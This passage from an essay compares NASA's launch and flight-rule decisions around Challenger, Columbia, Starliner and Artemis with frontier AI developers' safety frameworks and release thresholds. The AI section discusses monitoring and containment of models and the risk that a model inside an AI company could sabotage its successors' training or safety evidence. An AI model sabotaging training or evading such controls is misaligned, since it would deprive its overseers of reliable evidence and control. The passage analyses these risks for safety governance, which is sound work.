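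The Mission Management Team discussed the ice at 9 a.m. NASA's engineers had calculated that pieces falling from the tower would miss the orbiter. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was less sure, because nobody had launched in such conditions. Its representative, Robert Glaysher, remembered saying, "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly." Aldrich remembered him declining to give an unqualified "go" but not asking for a delay. At the hearings, General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, said that the usual choice was go or no-go, not "maybe". The Commission found that the ice had not caused the accident and that Rockwell's position had been ambiguous, but it called the decision to launch questionable. A manager who hears anything short of a clear "go" should treat it as a "no-go" until someone clarifies it.

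*Challenger* lifted off at 11:38 a.m., two hours late because of the ice. *Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the House of Representatives' science committee, reconstructs what probably happened next. Smoke puffed from the lowest field joint on the right booster until 2.7 seconds after ignition, when burnt material plugged the leak. At about 37 seconds the Shuttle hit strong wind shear. At 58 seconds a flame appeared at the same joint, and within a few seconds it burned through to the hydrogen in the external tank.

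Factors other than cold probably contributed to the leak. The committee's investigators calculated that the gap at the point of the leak was 0.004 inches wide before ignition, when it should have been about 0.020. This left gas little room to get behind the O-ring and push it into place. Rainwater might also have frozen in the joint and lifted the secondary O-ring. Thiokol later calculated that the joint was at 16°F, while the Rogers Commission lists it at 31°F.

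### What NASA overrode

The general launch criterion for air temperature was a minimum of 31°F. Launching on time, with 26°F forecast, would have violated it, but the air had warmed to 36°F by the launch at 11:38. Mulloy could therefore say truthfully that no launch criteria for the booster had been violated and that there was no waiver to request that night.

McDonald thought that this missed the purpose of the criteria. He had assumed that NASA based each temperature limit on the minimum temperatures to which the vehicle's parts were certified, so a booster certified to 40°F should have meant a launch limit of at least 40°F. Nobody had written that limit, so the engineers, who believed they were defending an existing rule, had to ask for a new one.

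NASA had already waived the requirement for a backup seal and the 1985 constraint. On January 27 its contractor Thiokol advised staying within the temperature range of past flights. This advice was less formal than the requirement or the constraint, and NASA's managers technically did not override it, because Thiokol withdrew it. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said afterwards that he would have expected the launch criteria to include a 53°F limit, and that if he had known about it, "we wouldn't have launched".

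The argument also reversed the burden of proof. At a normal readiness review, a contractor had to show that its hardware was safe. Boisjoly said that this time the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund noticed the change only days later. He told the Rogers Commission that his team had tried to prove the motor would fail, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

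Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that cold joints always fail. Five of *Challenger*'s six field joints held, so the claim was false. If the engineers could not have met that standard of proof even for this launch, the standard could not have protected any crew.

Mulloy had a point about new rules on the eve of a launch. Limits invented under pressure are often poor, and 53°F was only the coldest temperature NASA had tried. But NASA could have waited two days to launch and argued about a permanent limit afterwards. His appeal to 24 successful flights was much weaker, since none of them had flown with O-rings below 53°F.

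### The flights missing from the chart

During the call, the managers compared flights with O-ring damage. The Rogers Commission later plotted the seven flights with damaged field joints against temperature, and the points show no clear pattern. The coldest of the seven, at 53°F, had two damaged joints, and so did the warmest, at 75°F.

This comparison leaves out the flights with no damage. The table below adds them, using the Commission's data for the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

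| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–70°F | 2 | 8 |
| 72–76°F | 1 | 5 |
| 79–81°F | 0 | 3 |

Every flight at 63°F or below had damage, against 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) = 0.004, or about 1 in 250.

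This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm was chosen after the results were known. The harsher leak test is another possible explanation, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it for the field joints. But the pattern holds among the 15 flights after that change. All four cold flights had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warm ones, and the probability of such a result by chance rises only to about 1 in 90.

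Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the same 23 flights to estimate the danger. They fitted a logistic regression, which assumes that the probability *p* of damage changes smoothly with the temperature *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *t*

The flight records determine *a* and *b*, and a negative *b* means damage becomes more likely as it gets colder. The statisticians then estimated how often damage would lead to a complete failure of a joint. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F.

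These figures are rough. The estimate for 31°F assumes that the curve keeps its shape 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. The choice of what to study was also made after it was known which part had failed. But the decision did not require a precise estimate. With the earlier illustrative figures of $10 billion for the loss of a crew and vehicle and $1 million for each day's delay, a two-day wait is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 5,000. The estimated reduction was 11 percentage points, more than 500 times that.

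The engineers could have made the table above in a few minutes if they had thought to include the undamaged flights. Thiokol had the temperatures, but neither it nor NASA had done this analysis in the year since STS-51-C. A National Academies committee that later reviewed how NASA analysed Shuttle hazards used the O-rings as an example of what trend analysis can reveal. A good table would have given Boisjoly an answer when someone asked him for numbers. Without one, NASA's managers were right that the data were inconclusive, but they should not have treated that as permission to launch.

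### Three explanations

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed the way NASA made the decision. Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". The Commission thought a launch would have been "highly unlikely" if senior officials had known everything. That is plausible, but it rests partly on what those officials said after seven people had died. Headquarters had heard about the erosion at a briefing the previous August and allowed flights to continue, though the briefing's conclusions did not mention temperature.

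The House committee blamed bad technical decisions over several years more than poor communication. *Casing Joint Design* singles out March 8, 1984, when NASA and Thiokol accepted an "allowable degree of erosion" in a joint that no longer worked as designed. On this view, better communication on January 27 might have saved *Challenger*, but later flights would still have used the same joint.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why capable people had made those technical decisions, and in a 1996 book on the launch she attributed them to what she called the *normalization of deviance*. Vaughan explains in *NASA Cultures* that engineers examined the first departure from the design, calculated that it was tolerable, and used that decision as a precedent for the next one. Bad flights alternated with good ones, so the engineers kept thinking they had solved the problem. Eventually erosion was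 so common that it seemed to show the joint was behaving as predicted. Tight budgets and schedules encouraged them to continue, as did the belief that following the procedures was enough. Vaughan later found the same pattern in the foam damage that preceded the loss of *Columbia*.

Her account fits the erosion record well. NASA moved from no contact with hot gas, to 0.053 inches of damage, to a calculated allowance of 0.090 inches, and each looked like a small step from the one before. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* reported that a month after the accident, officials at Marshall were still saying that nobody should fault the launch criteria, since they had always worked before.

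It fits the night of January 27 less well. Boisjoly, Thompson and Ebeling did not regard the joint as normal and had been saying so for months. Their managers heard them and chose otherwise, which looks more like a conflict over who had the power to decide. The introduction to *NASA Cultures* describes a reading closer to this by the historian Brown, who saw a widening separation between the managers who controlled the Shuttle and the engineers who understood it.

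Another objection is that people broke rules as well as following them. Marshall was supposed to report the 1985 constraint to Houston but did not. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the Commission concluded that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. A theory about gradual drift can make such failures sound like nobody's fault. Vaughan would reply that replacing the managers does not help if their successors work under the same pressures. But an organisation can change those pressures and still hold people responsible for what they concealed.

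The idea is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. The Shuttle had anomalies on every flight, and NASA could not have stopped for all of them. Bob Sieck said in his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that engineers routinely relaxed inspections after a couple of years of good results and tightened them after accidents. Some of that is ordinary learning, and to tell it from drift, engineers need to know whether they understand the cause of an anomaly and whether the next flight will face the same conditions. In January 1986 they disagreed about how far the joint opened, and the next flight would be far colder than any before it.

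### The new temperature limits

The Shuttle did not fly again until September 1988. The launch criteria proposed that year, as reprinted by the National Academies, replaced the 31°F minimum with two higher ones. The air could not stay below 37°F for more than 30 minutes between the start of fuelling and liftoff if the wind was 5 knots or more. In lighter wind the minimum was 47°F, presumably because still air near the tank of very cold propellant gets colder than the air around the pad. *Challenger* would have failed either test, because the temperature was in the twenties overnight and 36°F at launch.

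The 1988 proposal also made weather in the booster recovery area a firm limit. Rough seas or poor visibility there would stop a launch, because engineers needed the boosters back to check the redesigned joints. In 1986 the limit had been advisory, and Aldrich could accept the loss of the parachutes.

Those joints had a third O-ring and a metal lip that kept the gap from opening as far. Electric heaters kept the seals at 75°F or above in any weather. That was warmer than the O-rings had been on 16 of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last.

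## Columbia and later anomalies that no rule covered

The limits NASA wrote after *Challenger* protected later crews from cold booster seals, but they did not address the fault that destroyed *Columbia*. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and struck the orbiter's left wing. NASA (2011) describes the foam as about two feet long and at least a foot wide, moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the orbiter. It damaged the reinforced carbon-carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, which took some of the worst heat of re-entry. During re-entry on February 1, hot gas burned into the wing, *Columbia* broke apart, and all seven people aboard died.

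The foam strike was well outside what the flight rules normally covered, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). But managers had 16 days to find out what damage it had done, far longer than anyone had on Apollo 14 or STS-51-F.

### Foam as a maintenance problem

The Shuttle's requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter. The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation over one of the fittings that attached the orbiter to the tank. The ramp had been shedding pieces since at least 1983. NASA recorded the 1983 loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant it had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Workers repaired the orbiter's tiles, and managers closed the record without addressing why the foam had come off.

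In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan points out that engineers had budgeted for replacing damaged tiles from the time they designed the Shuttle. The normalization of deviance therefore began before the first flight, and unlike the O-ring problem, it left no series of memos from worried engineers. The Board's report supports her account, but it isn't independent evidence, because she was on the Board's staff and wrote most of one chapter.

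In October 2002, a piece of foam from the same ramp hit a booster on mission STS-112. NASA's photo analysts recommended calling this an in-flight anomaly too. Managers instead assigned an "action" to study the cause, and let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s. Because they had assigned only an action, nobody had to discuss the foam at *Columbia*'s readiness review, and the review's documents do not mention it.

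Managers had accepted the foam loss at the review for the flight in between, STS-113. The tank project argued in its slides that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, and NASA's safety office put the chance of no loss from the same area at 99 percent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted losses from that area on 7 of the 72 flights with usable photographs, or about one in ten. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), compared with 2 percent using the safety office's figure.

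The safe record was also weak evidence, as it would be when Griffin made a similar argument in 2006. At one foam loss in ten flights, 112 flights would include about 11 losses. Even if one loss in ten were fatal, there would be about a 31 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 11) that none of the 11 did serious harm.

Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team during *Columbia*'s flight, had been at the STS-113 review. On January 21, with *Columbia* in orbit, she looked at the slides again and told her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She had gone back to them because she also had a management role in the next launch, which NASA might have to delay if the rationale did not hold up. Headquarters was determined to launch a new space station module by February 2004, and the schedule had no slack left.

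### Three requests for a photograph

Photo analysts noticed the strike on the second day of the flight. None of the launch cameras showed the impact clearly, and one was out of focus, so the analysts asked for pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. When debris hit *Atlantis* in 1988, Mission Control had the crew inspect the shuttle with a camera on its robot arm, but *Columbia* had no arm on this flight.

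NASA had a procedure for "out-of-family" events, meaning those outside its experience. The engineers analysing such an event were supposed to become a "tiger team", with defined duties and managers in charge. The contractor that ran much of the Shuttle's operations classified the strike as out-of-family, but nobody designated a tiger team. The engineers became a Debris Assessment Team, which no manager directed.

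Their main tool was Crater, a formula for the depth of damage to a tile. Engineers had checked it against debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the team estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches. The formula gave a depth greater than the tile's thickness. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's stronger bottom layer. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, indicated that debris hitting the leading edge at more than 15 degrees could get through. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees, but the team discounted this result too because foam is less dense than ice.

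The introduction to *NASA Cultures* reports Brown's view that engineers did not know Crater's limits because a computer did the calculation for them. That can only be part of the explanation, because the analyst who ran Crater had reservations about using it for such a large piece of foam, and the team warned the manager it reported to that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test debris.

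The team wanted photographs to find out where the foam had hit. By January 22 NASA's managers had received three separate requests for pictures, and two of them had contacted the Defense Department. Ham asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images, but she did not ask the team analysing the strike. Nobody she asked had one, and NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it. A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". To show such a need, the engineers had to have evidence of serious damage, which they could not get without the pictures.

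Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair from NASA, drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not send it because he did not want to go around his superiors. On January 24 a manager summarised the team's analysis for the Mission Management Team without showing its charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said nobody saw a safety-of-flight issue. Ham asked whether it was only a matter of repairs after landing, and he said it was. The official minutes left out the discussion. The Mission Management Team met five times during the flight, although the programme's rules required daily meetings.

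The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the strike was dangerous, when normally somebody would have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal in 1986. The safety staff at the meetings were passive. When Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, heard about a possible request for pictures, he deferred to the Shuttle's managers.

### Whether anything could be done

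Ham also said that there was not much anyone could do about damage in orbit. This belief could settle the question of photographs by itself. The comparison for holding a countdown, the probability of disaster *p* times the loss *L* against the cost *C*, needs one more factor here: *r*, the chance of saving the crew if someone finds the damage in time. Looking is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

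Taking pictures to look for damage is never worthwhile if there is no chance of saving the crew, however likely the damage is. But suppose the chance of fatal damage is only 1 in 1,000, the chance of saving the crew if it is found is 1 in 3, and, for illustration, the loss of a crew counts as $6 billion. The pictures are then worth up to $2 million.

Ham had a point about re-entry, because flying it differently could do little to protect a damaged wing. According to the rationale for a later flight rule, NASA's simulations after the accident showed that making a Shuttle much lighter and aiming its descent differently would cool the wing's leading edge by about 5 percent, and holding the nose higher would cool it by about another 5 percent. So a crew with a hole in the wing would still have needed a repair or another vehicle.

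Nobody had checked whether either was possible. NASA later worked out for the Board that the crew could have made their carbon dioxide absorbers last until February 15. Staff working around the clock could have had *Atlantis* ready to launch on February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. The rescue would have needed a flawless countdown, and *Atlantis* would have flown with the same foam. Managers would also have had to know about the damage before the seventh day of the flight, January 22. NASA cancelled the request for pictures that day. Even if the request had gone ahead that morning, it might have been too late, but the first request had come five days earlier.

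### Rules for a damaged heat shield

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended inspecting the heat shield early in every mission and developing ways to repair it in orbit. The annex for STS-120, in 2007, shows how NASA turned these recommendations into flight rules.

On the second day of that flight, the crew were to scan the nose and the leading edges of the wings with sensors on a long boom. On the third day, they were to turn the Shuttle's underside towards the space station so that the station's crew could photograph it. Sensors inside the wings also recorded impacts during launch. The flight plan included all of this, so no engineer had to show a mandatory need for it.

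Engineers then analysed the results, and the Mission Management Team placed the heat shield in one of four classes under rule 10A_A2-5:

| Class | Condition of the heat shield | In an emergency | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-go for deorbit | Nobody can clear the damage through analysis, tests or similar damage on past flights | Stay in orbit and wait for rescue | Repair if feasible; if not, wait for rescue |
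| Damaged | The structure underneath is likely to be significantly weaker | Land | Repair before a normal landing, unless that is riskier than landing unrepaired |
| Degraded | Some local weakening, with about the usual risk to the crew | Land | Consider a repair |
| Acceptable | Engineers have reviewed all the images and cleared the shield | Land | No restrictions |

The rule accepted the danger of waiting on the station for another Shuttle, even in an emergency, if nobody could clear the damage.

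The rationale is less demanding than the rule, because it reserves the no-go class for damage so severe that the crew could not survive re-entry. The two agree if engineers know how bad the damage is, but in 2003 they did not know. A manager could have cited the rule to keep the crew in orbit or the rationale to bring them home. The rule also lets engineers clear damage if similar damage was harmless on past flights, which is close to the argument that had reassured managers about the foam.

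Rule 10A_A2-4 covered failures that happened before the inspection was complete. If an engine failure forced the crew to abort during the climb, controllers were to assume that the heat shield was sound. The same applied in orbit if a serious failure meant landing immediately or at the next chance to reach a main landing site. The same assumption was a mistake in 2003, but these crews would face a known danger with little time. For example, one kind of abort had to begin within four minutes of liftoff, too soon for anyone to find and analyse a foam strike.

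As an exception in orbit, controllers could consider continuing with the inspection if a failure called for an early landing but several sources pointed to a serious strike. An earlier draft, still visible as deleted text, would have treated the shield as suspect after a single indication until engineers showed that it could survive re-entry. The final wording reduces the risk that one false reading keeps a crew in a failing Shuttle, but it also gives less weight to a single correct reading.

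### Technical authority

The accident investigators also proposed an independent technical authority, outside the Shuttle programme, to control the programme's technical standards. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers from technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. It could therefore have overruled the managers who classified the STS-112 foam loss as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

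NASA first set up this authority under its chief engineer, and later divided it among engineering, safety and crew health. Its engineers work alongside a programme but answer to people outside it. If they disagree with the programme's managers, they can appeal to more senior officials, up to the Administrator.

O'Connor's written "no-go" on STS-121 was an improvement on 2003, when he deferred to managers. But the Administrator could overrule it, so it was weaker than the sole power over waivers that the investigators had proposed. NASA's other changes were also incomplete. BTW Media reports that an independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the Shuttle flew again in 2005.

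### Starliner's crewed test

On June 5, 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on the first crewed test of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to take astronauts to the space station. NASA had planned a flight of 8 to 14 days. Starliner leaked helium, the gas that pushes propellant to its thrusters, and five thrusters shut down as it approached the station. For a while the capsule could not fully control its movement, according to investigators' findings reported in SpaceQ. The crew and controllers got four of the five thrusters working again, and Starliner docked.

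NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and arguing about whether the crew could return in Starliner. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Investigators later thought that some propellant had probably turned to vapour and that Teflon parts had bulged into the valves, restricting the flow. But in February 2026 Aerospace America reported that the root cause was still unknown.

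NASA's decision to return Starliner without its crew is better justified by what it knew beforehand than by how the flight went. Nobody could fully explain the thruster failures, and the astronauts had another way home. The Shuttle's rule for damage that engineers could not clear would have led to the same decision. Another part of Starliner's propulsion system failed on the way down, and NASASpaceflight (2026) takes this as a sign that NASA had chosen correctly. But the capsule landed successfully, so a crew might well have survived.

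The way NASA reached it was less reassuring. When NASA released an independent investigation in February 2026, Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had let its wish for two companies that could carry crews influence engineering and operational decisions. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reported that the investigators described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) describes an inquiry that found managers had ignored dissent and people had berated safety engineers.

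How NASA classified problems also mattered with Starliner. The Space Review reports that Isaacman said inquiries into the spacecraft's earlier problems had sometimes stopped short of the root cause or accepted an unexplained anomaly. Astronomy reports that NASA did not at first declare the 2024 flight a mishap, partly out of concern for its reputation. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, and said it would not fly another crew on Starliner until it had understood and corrected the causes.

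### The Artemis heat shield

NASA had to settle a similar question about the Orion capsule before launch, because a crew on the way back from the Moon cannot wait for another vehicle. Orion survived re-entry on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, but chunks of its heat shield broke off. NASA had already installed a shield with a similar problem on the Artemis II capsule.

Stahl (2026) reports in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that engineers took more than a year to find an explanation they trusted. The shield's material produced gas as it heated but was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up until the shield cracked. The engineers proposed keeping the shield for Artemis II and bringing the capsule in on a steeper path to avoid the kind of heating that had caused the cracks.

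Paul Sean Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, chaired an independent review. He had expected to tell the engineers that their plan would never work, but they persuaded him. Several former astronauts warned that changing the path was not enough. Hill thought they lacked information, because his team had needed weeks to understand the problem, even with help from NASA's engineers. Two of the astronauts met Hill's team and the engineers in January 2026, and Stahl writes that the two appeared to accept the decision afterwards.

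An argument that takes specialists weeks to follow is hard for outsiders to check, and Hill's team had learned part of this one from the people who made it. Still, NASA treated this damage far more seriously than it had treated the foam. It delayed the next flight, looked for the cause, and asked people outside the project to examine its explanation. Because NASA changed the flight path but not the shield, the plan's safety depended heavily on that explanation being right.

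Artemis II launched with the unchanged shield on April 1, 2026. A safe landing is weak evidence for the engineers' explanation, since Artemis I also landed safely. The shield's condition after the steeper re-entry is a better test, because the shield should lose much less material if the explanation is right.

Managers also had to deal with a small helium leak in Orion's propulsion system during the flight. On April 8 they cancelled a manual steering session for the crew and used the time to collect data on the leak. According to Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026), the leak did not endanger the return. In 2003, by contrast, one of Ham's concerns had been that turning *Columbia* for a photograph would interrupt its experiments.

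### Writing a rule for the unforeseen

NASA could have had a rule in 2003 that covered the foam strike without mentioning foam. It might have read:

*If something happens that no rule covers, treat it as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe. Collect the data that the engineers analysing it request. The chair of the Mission Management Team will decide what to do after hearing from those engineers directly.*

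The default in the first sentence needs to specify an action, and the right action depends on the crew's options. On the pad, the launch team can hold the countdown. In orbit, a crew with plenty of supplies and another way home can stay there. For a crew whose vehicle is losing power, waiting may be the most dangerous choice. The rule book therefore needs a different default for each phase of a flight.

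The duty to collect data could also take up too much of a crew's limited time, because every Shuttle flight had anomalies. Routine inspections work well only for parts that somebody already worries about. For everything else, engineers could be allowed to order observations that need few resources without justifying them, while a manager who refused one that needs many would have to give a written reason.

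Naming someone to decide helps only if that person has no strong reason to avoid bad news. Everyone knew in 2003 that Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, but she was also preparing for the next launch. Someone other than the decision-maker should also be able to classify an event as unusual. In 2002, managers postponed the search for the cause of the foam loss by classifying the loss as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

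## What AI developers now decide before a release

AI developers also write rules for dangers they have not yet encountered. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first *frontier safety framework*, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had such a policy by 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google base theirs on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or stop.

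### From training to release

A frontier model starts with a training run of weeks or months, in which computers adjust billions of numbers called *weights* until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. The company's staff often start using it at this stage. Testers try to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and engineers add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Senior managers then approve the release, and customers get access.

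OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These controls are the closest equivalent in AI development to the Shuttle's automatic cutoffs, because they take effect without a meeting.

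A company can reverse much of this process. It can stop a training run and go back to a saved copy, losing the computing done since that copy was saved. It can withdraw a model from its staff. If customers reach the model through the company's own servers, it can restrict access or shut the model off, although it cannot undo what people have already done with it.

If a thief copies a model's weights, or the company publishes them, nobody can recall them, and whoever has them may be able to remove the safeguards. Some harm during internal use could also be permanent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers the possibility that a model working inside an AI company could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. It adds that sabotage would generally be irreversible only if nobody noticed it.

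A launch director knows when the boosters will light and can schedule the last checks just before then, but an AI developer might be irreversibly committed to a release months before its date, while managers still think the decision is open.

### The frameworks as launch criteria

The table lays out the three frameworks much as NASA's printed form laid out the Shuttle's launch criteria. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April and covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*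 that the company was rewriting it by August.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Help with chemical and biological weapons; capacity for sabotage; automation of research | Help with biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research; ability to evade oversight |
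| Limit | Thresholds in words, with some numbers for AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels in words, with a number for self-improvement | "Critical" levels and lower "tracked" levels, in words |
| When | A risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis when a much more capable model comes out | During development and before release | Before a new frontier model's first outside release; again if a later version is much more capable |
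| Action | Publish the analysis and explain whether the benefits justify the risks | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: halt development until the company has specified safeguards | Add safeguards until the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
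| Who else can say no | The board and a separate trust, if the case rests heavily on what competitors are doing | A board committee oversees the decisions | Nobody named |
| Exceptions | Later reports must describe noteworthy departures from stated safeguards | Safeguards may change if a rival has released a similar model | Small private releases may skip the test; rivals' weaker safeguards count in favour of release |

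None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google frameworks sets a test score at which a release must stop. A typical threshold is OpenAI's "High" level for biology, which a model reaches if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat. Someone has to decide what counts as meaningful and which tests would show it. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle such questions, so it asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

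Developers also differ in which capabilities they set thresholds for. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for hacking, which a model would cross if it was good enough at breaking into computers. Anthropic has none for hacking, so a model would not cross an Anthropic threshold just by being exceptionally good at it.

Google comes closest to NASA's practice of leaving a margin. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full test. But if a model reaches an alert threshold and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google may respond by moving the threshold. That could be a sensible correction if the threshold was badly placed, but it also means changing a limit after seeing the test result.

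In the table, the companies differ most on who decides. Anthropic names two officials, but its policy has no procedure for when they disagree. Google does not identify the people or committee that must accept the risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomes the new lower thresholds and stronger security but calls the governance section thin. Neither company's framework includes anything like a go/no-go poll. Anthropic does share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report policy breaches anonymously.

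### Measuring a runaway

The thresholds for AI research use the most numbers, and they show how hard it is to choose a useful number. The fear is that AI will speed up the development of better AI, which will speed up development further, until new dangers appear faster than anyone can test for them.

Anthropic's threshold has two versions. A model crosses the first if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second requires AI progress to double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, a year at the doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

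In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would compare progress with past rates, not with what would have happened without AI. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it. Measured progress stays the same, so the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then simply continue. But if the shortage ended, the rate of progress could double almost at once, and the company would see this in its measurements only afterwards. In its list of changes, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

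OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement also has two versions. One is a research agent better than any human. The other is several months in which each full generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks. If "several" means three, OpenAI could build about three new generations before it was sure it had crossed the threshold. The framework labels the second version a lagging indicator.

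### Astra reaches "Critical"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, based on recent evaluations, the company "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

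OpenAI warned the public without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. That was a better response to uncertainty than Thiokol's engineers got in 1986. The 2025 framework's rule for halting development was less like a launch criterion. It set the point at which OpenAI would stop, but not the conditions for starting again. Development was to halt "until we have specified safeguards" that would meet a Critical standard, and the framework contained no such standard.

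On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company's work on monitoring and containment had become more urgent. It cited Astra and a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Constantin reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Two days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections.

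The release came 27 days after the first warning. The protections may have been good, and the computing overhead suggests that OpenAI made a real sacrifice for them. But the company was working out what "safe enough" meant for a Critical model when it already had one finished or nearly finished. NASA's managers, by contrast, wrote the waiver for the Shuttle's fuel sensors before the countdown began.

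### How the commitments have changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy was closer to a launch criterion than the current one is. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version tied each level of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The company has since published eight more versions, five of them in 2026. It posts each with a marked-up comparison to the previous one, so outsiders can trace the changes much as readers of NASA's flight rules could.

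In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

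On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, so that the standard no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model with that level of safeguards. Anthropic argued on technical grounds that the standard was meant for dangers that came mostly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of theft hardly affected those dangers. That may be right, but the timing makes it harder to know whether Anthropic would have looked for this argument if it had not been about to release a model.

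The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version, which Anthropic (2026) presented as the result of more than two years' experience, separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the stricter requirements in the second group and said it could not promise to follow them alone.

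OpenAI had loosened its own rule the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it could release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had released something similar.

### If a competitor goes first

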